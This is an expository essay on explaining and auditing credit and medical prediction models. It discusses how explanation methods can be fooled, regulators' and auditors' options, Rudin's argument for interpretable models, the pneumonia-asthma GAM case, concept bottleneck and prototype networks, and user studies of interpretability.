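A company willing to cheat can also give a biased model harmless-looking explanations, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed. Both methods rely on altered versions of an application, many of which are unlike any real applicant, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. A dishonest bank could build a system that recognises these versions. The system would subtract 0.5 points from applicants from the district when an application looks real, and ignore the district when it looks artificial. Because the explanation depends largely on the artificial applications, the district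 would hardly appear in it.

Bordt and colleagues say that an auditor could in principle find some of these tricks by reading the code. Ordinary choices are harder to challenge, because a bank can usually give a respectable reason for its reference group or type of model. Their experiments show how much freedom a company has to choose, but don't measure how often companies choose dishonestly. A bank also has more reason to be honest with a regulator it deals with every year than with a stranger it writes to once, because the regulator may eventually catch it.

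### Audits and access to the model

Bordt and colleagues prefer to test the model directly. An auditor who can submit applications and see the scores would change only the applicant's district. The applicant's score would rise from 0.75 to 1.25, and no choice of reference group could hide that. The auditor could also compare the bank's approval rates across groups, either for all applicants or only for those who would repay. She should use realistic applications, because her results could be misleading too if the system detects artificial ones.

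Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the model doesn't need the company's explanations. She needs that access even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, and once she has it, she can look for discrimination without the explanation. This is convincing when she already knows what to look for, but with hundreds of features, she may need an explanation to suggest a test, as the heatmaps did for the horse classifier. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation methods, but insist that she design and run them herself, because they object mainly to letting the company control the explanation.

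An auditor with access to the source code and training data can also check that the bank used its explanation software properly, retrain the model with other settings and produce her own explanations. But she still can't prove that one of several reasonable explanations is the correct one. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how much an auditor can establish with either kind of access, and that she may lack the resources for all these tests.

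Regulators could also reduce a company's freedom by fixing the method and the reference group in advance. Such a rule could be useful even if, as Bordt and colleagues argue, there is no objective reason to prefer one explanation method over the others. Accounting standards, for example, settle many questions that have several defensible answers, which makes it harder for companies to pick the most flattering one. If the rule made all applicants the reference group, the bank would have to report that the district lowered the score by 0.4. But the bank could still influence the explanations through its choice of model. In an experiment on the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another.

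An individual applicant can't audit a bank, and a single refusal letter that mentions only income looks ordinary. But applicants can compare their letters. If people from one district find that the bank required each of them to earn £30,000, while people elsewhere got loans with incomes of £20,000, they have evidence of the deduction even though no letter mentioned it. They would need many letters and someone to collect them.

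### The right to contest

Suppose the bank is honest and tells the applicant that it deducted half a point for her district. She now has a faithful explanation that she can understand, but she still has no loan. Longo and colleagues argue that explanations do little to correct the imbalance of power between individuals and companies unless people can also contest the decision. A model can correctly follow rules that are illegal or unfair. Longo and colleagues therefore want companies to justify their decisions as well as explain them. The bank would have to show that the deduction is lawful and doesn't discriminate, and someone with the authority to overturn the decision would have to consider her objection.

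The GDPR gives people a right to contest decisions made solely by automated means, and the Court of Justice has now tied the explanation to that right. But contesting a decision takes time and confidence, and Bordt and colleagues note that GDPR enforcement is generally weak. A successful challenge may also help only the person who brings it. If the bank gives this applicant her loan but keeps its model, her neighbours will still lose half a point.

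For this reason, Longo and colleagues think individual rights can't fully solve the problem. They propose involving the people affected, especially vulnerable groups, while a company is still designing its system. They compare this to environmental impact assessments and workers' participation in business decisions. Residents of the district could then object to the deduction before the bank refused anyone, without having to reconstruct it from refusal letters. Longo and colleagues offer no evidence that consultation changes what companies build, and residents would have little power if the bank could hear their objections and still keep the deduction.

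## Would models built to be understood avoid the problem?

If a bank published its scoring formula, applicants could see a half-point deduction in it without having to compare refusal letters. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read in this way, not on black boxes with explanations attached. For tables of data, such models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes. They are harder to build for images, and people who can read a model don't necessarily make better decisions with it.

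### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box exactly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell in which cases.

An explanation can also predict a black box's outputs well and still get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the program US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Even if race is not an input, scores that track it through other features could still be unfair.

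This argument works well against global surrogates, which approximate the whole model, but less well against narrower explanations. A counterfactual can be exactly true even though it leaves out most of what a lender's model does. Rudin objects that partial explanations may leave out too much to be useful. She shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither explains the network's choice of label.

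Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules. It predicts that a person released from jail will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that the rules and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, independently of each other, about 73% of the forms will contain a mistake. The rules also make some objections easier, because anyone can see that they treat young men differently from young women and can argue about whether they should.

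An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in under a minute by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

### The asthma term

A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible than a short list of rules. Its formula is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p).$$

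For a model that predicts deaths, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is a patient's probability of dying, and $g$ converts it to a scale on which effects add up, such as the log odds. $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve the model learns for one feature. A doctor can read one value off each curve and add the values up to get the patient's risk. In a linear model every curve is a straight line, but here the risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb.

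An additive model can't represent features whose effects depend on each other. Suppose older patients recover only with a drug, and younger patients recover only without it. Whatever the curves for age and the drug look like, the scores for "older with the drug" and "younger without it" add up to the same total as the scores for the other two combinations, so the model can't score both groups that recover above both groups that don't. Adding a term $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ for the pair of features solves this, and people can still read the term as a heat map.

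Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the best-known use of such a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers had tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a separate system that learned readable rules produced one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent those patients home.

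The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of these pneumonia cases and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 graphs, one for each of its 46 features and ten pairs of features. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

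Developers need medical knowledge as well as a readable graph to repair the model. They can't tell from the data how many patients with asthma would die without intensive care, because most of them received it. If developers delete asthma and retrain the model, it may learn part of the same pattern from a related feature such as wheezing.

A post-hoc explanation, such as SHAP values for asthma, might also have revealed the problem, as a heatmap revealed the copyright tag on the horse pictures. The additive model's advantage is that its 56 graphs are the whole model, so a doctor who checks them all has checked everything in it. That advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on thousands of features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and few doctors would read thousands of graphs.

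### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with two kinds of black box, random forests and boosted trees. AUC, the measure in the table, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
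| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as loan applications. In a 2018 competition to explain black boxes that predicted credit defaults, an additive model performed as well as the black boxes. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

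Rudin develops interpretable models herself, and her comparisons predate the strongest current models for tables. Newer results partly support her view. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets, but lose accuracy where many features act together. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tables that is interpretable by design. In its developers' tests on six datasets, it matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, on two and scored slightly lower on four.

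Choosing among interpretable models is also difficult. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, the best methods were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and Explainable Boosting Machines, a descendant of Caruana and colleagues' additive models. For classification, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would perform best. Methods that force a model to stay small also took much longer to train. The study didn't include black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy these methods lose by comparison.

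The black boxes have also improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 carefully chosen datasets. Most models did best when the researchers combined many tuned versions of them, and combining different types of model did better still. A person who can read one additive model may not be able to read a weighted mixture of it with a dozen others. On small datasets, tabular foundation models did best. These models learn from a large collection of tables before they are applied to the user's data.

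Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one of these models, which is trained on artificial tables. A user gives it her training data along with the new cases, and it predicts without fitting a separate model to her data. She therefore has no small fitted model to inspect, only a general network of 53 million parameters that processes her whole table. Prior Labs also reports computing SHAP values up to 120 times faster, but this does not make the explanations more faithful.

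According to Prior Labs, its best version leads every rival from other developers by more than 200 points on TabArena's rating scale. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of comparisons, but the scale doesn't measure the size of each win, so a model could win most comparisons by margins too small to matter to a hospital. These are also the developer's own results, and one of TabArena's authors is affiliated with Prior Labs. A hospital would have to measure the difference on its own patients before deciding whether a readable model performs well enough.

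Developers may be able to combine models built to be understood with more opaque ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a foundation model to pick which pairs of features an additive model should include.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin argues that accurate, readable models might exist in many fields because a limited amount of data usually isn't enough to identify a single best model. She calls the models with close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

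The earlier example of steady incomes and permanent contracts shows how such a set arises. A complicated model that used both features would make the same decisions as a simple model that used either one alone, so the developer could choose a simple model without losing accuracy.

When many models are about equally accurate, a bank can choose among them for reasons other than simplicity. It might find one that predicts repayment just as well without using an applicant's district, and it would then struggle to defend deducting points for district. But Rudin acknowledges that a small change to the data may lead an algorithm to a completely different model that is just as accurate. The reasons for refusing an applicant could then change too.

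The argument makes it likely that a simple model will perform well, but doesn't guarantee it. A large set of models that perform about equally well can contain only complicated ones. More data may also rule out models that once looked as good as the best. The only way to find out whether a given problem has a good simple model is to search for one, which can be computationally hard.

### Concepts and prototypes for images

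Short rules work for loan applications because words like "income" already mean something to people. A short rule about individual pixels would explain nothing. A concept bottleneck model deals with this by making a network describe the image before classifying it:

1. People choose a set of concepts, such as "pointed ears", and label the training images with them.
2. A neural network learns to give each image a score between 0 and 1 for every concept.
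3. A simple model predicts the class from those scores alone.

A user can read the scores and correct them. For example, if a network misses a bird's striped wing, she can change the "striped wing" score to 1 and see whether the predicted species changes.

However, the scores can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose every wolf and husky in the earlier example has pointed ears, so the concept can't separate the two. The network gives "pointed ears" 0.95 when there is snow in the picture and 0.85 when there isn't. Both scores correctly mean "yes", but the simple model can learn to answer "wolf" above 0.9. Its explanation will then cite the animal's ears, even though the answer depended on the snow. A user who corrects a husky's score from 0.85 to 1 will change a right answer into a wrong one.

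Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes this leak. The model then can't tell the two animals apart, which at least shows that it needs more concepts. Adding a concept means labelling the training images again, and labelling 10,000 images with 100 concepts takes a million judgements. A missing concept is also a bigger problem here than in a post-hoc method, which only leaves it out of the explanation. A bottleneck model without leaks can't use the concept at all, so it may lose accuracy.

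Prototype networks avoid the labelling. Rudin describes ProtoPNet, which she helped to develop and which did well in the survey of animal photographs. During training, it selects parts of training images as prototypes of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new image, it finds the part most similar to each prototype and scores the similarity. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. If a bird's head scores 0.9 with a weight of 2 and its throat scores 0.5 with a weight of 1, "sparrow" gets 2.3 points. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train than ordinary ones but about as accurate.

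Rudin also says that these explanations are the network's actual computations. This is true of the weighted sum, but the similarities still come from an ordinary deep network whose calculations nobody can read. Two patches may count as similar because of their colour or lighting when a person sees only two heads of the same shape, or no resemblance at all. Rudin herself writes cautiously that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" with a sparrow's. To find out what the network compares, a researcher would have to run the same kind of experiment that a black box requires, changing the colour or the shape separately and watching the similarity score.

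Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% of the 617 papers they examined were about concept-based explanations, though this figure includes post-hoc methods. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say many modern models have no known interpretable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin is one of the paper's ten authors.

### Do people decide better with a model they can read?

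Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. One group had no model. The others had a linear model with either two or eight features, and either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. On ordinary apartments, both models predicted the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

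People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. They should have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result.

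Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the difference between the clear and black-box groups essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. These results fit the information-overload explanation, and a warning about unusual cases would be easy to add to a real system.

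The evidence about mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments, one of which the researchers invented, and the participants weren't property experts. The results are also consistent with the pneumonia case, because Caruana and colleagues checked a model's terms for faults before anyone used it, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A readable model may therefore help the people who inspect it more than the people who use it, who can still rely on it too much.

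### What interpretable models leave unsolved

A short list of rules or a small additive model needs no faithfulness test, because the model itself is the explanation. Methods can still disagree about which feature mattered most. The lender's formula, which added up years in a job and savings, was fully readable, and two methods still ranked its features in opposite orders. But an applicant who has the formula can ignore both rankings and calculate how a change would affect her score.

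The loan applicant still can't calculate how a raise would affect her debt, because the formula only describes the lender's decision. Scientists face a similar limit. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces an additive model made of visible rules, warns that its rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or the way people collected the data, and that nobody should treat them as causal without checking. Using the asthma term to guide treatment would have been a serious mistake, even though the term was easy to read.

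A model can also be simple but secret. Rudin writes that the documentation of COMPAS suggests that people could interpret the model if its owner published it. The owner has little reason to publish it, since few courts would pay for three rules they could apply by hand. She therefore proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal is to make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This is easier to defend, because a regulator wouldn't have to decide how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal. It would also produce the comparisons that this debate lacks, although a company that wanted to keep its black box could put little effort into the interpretable models.
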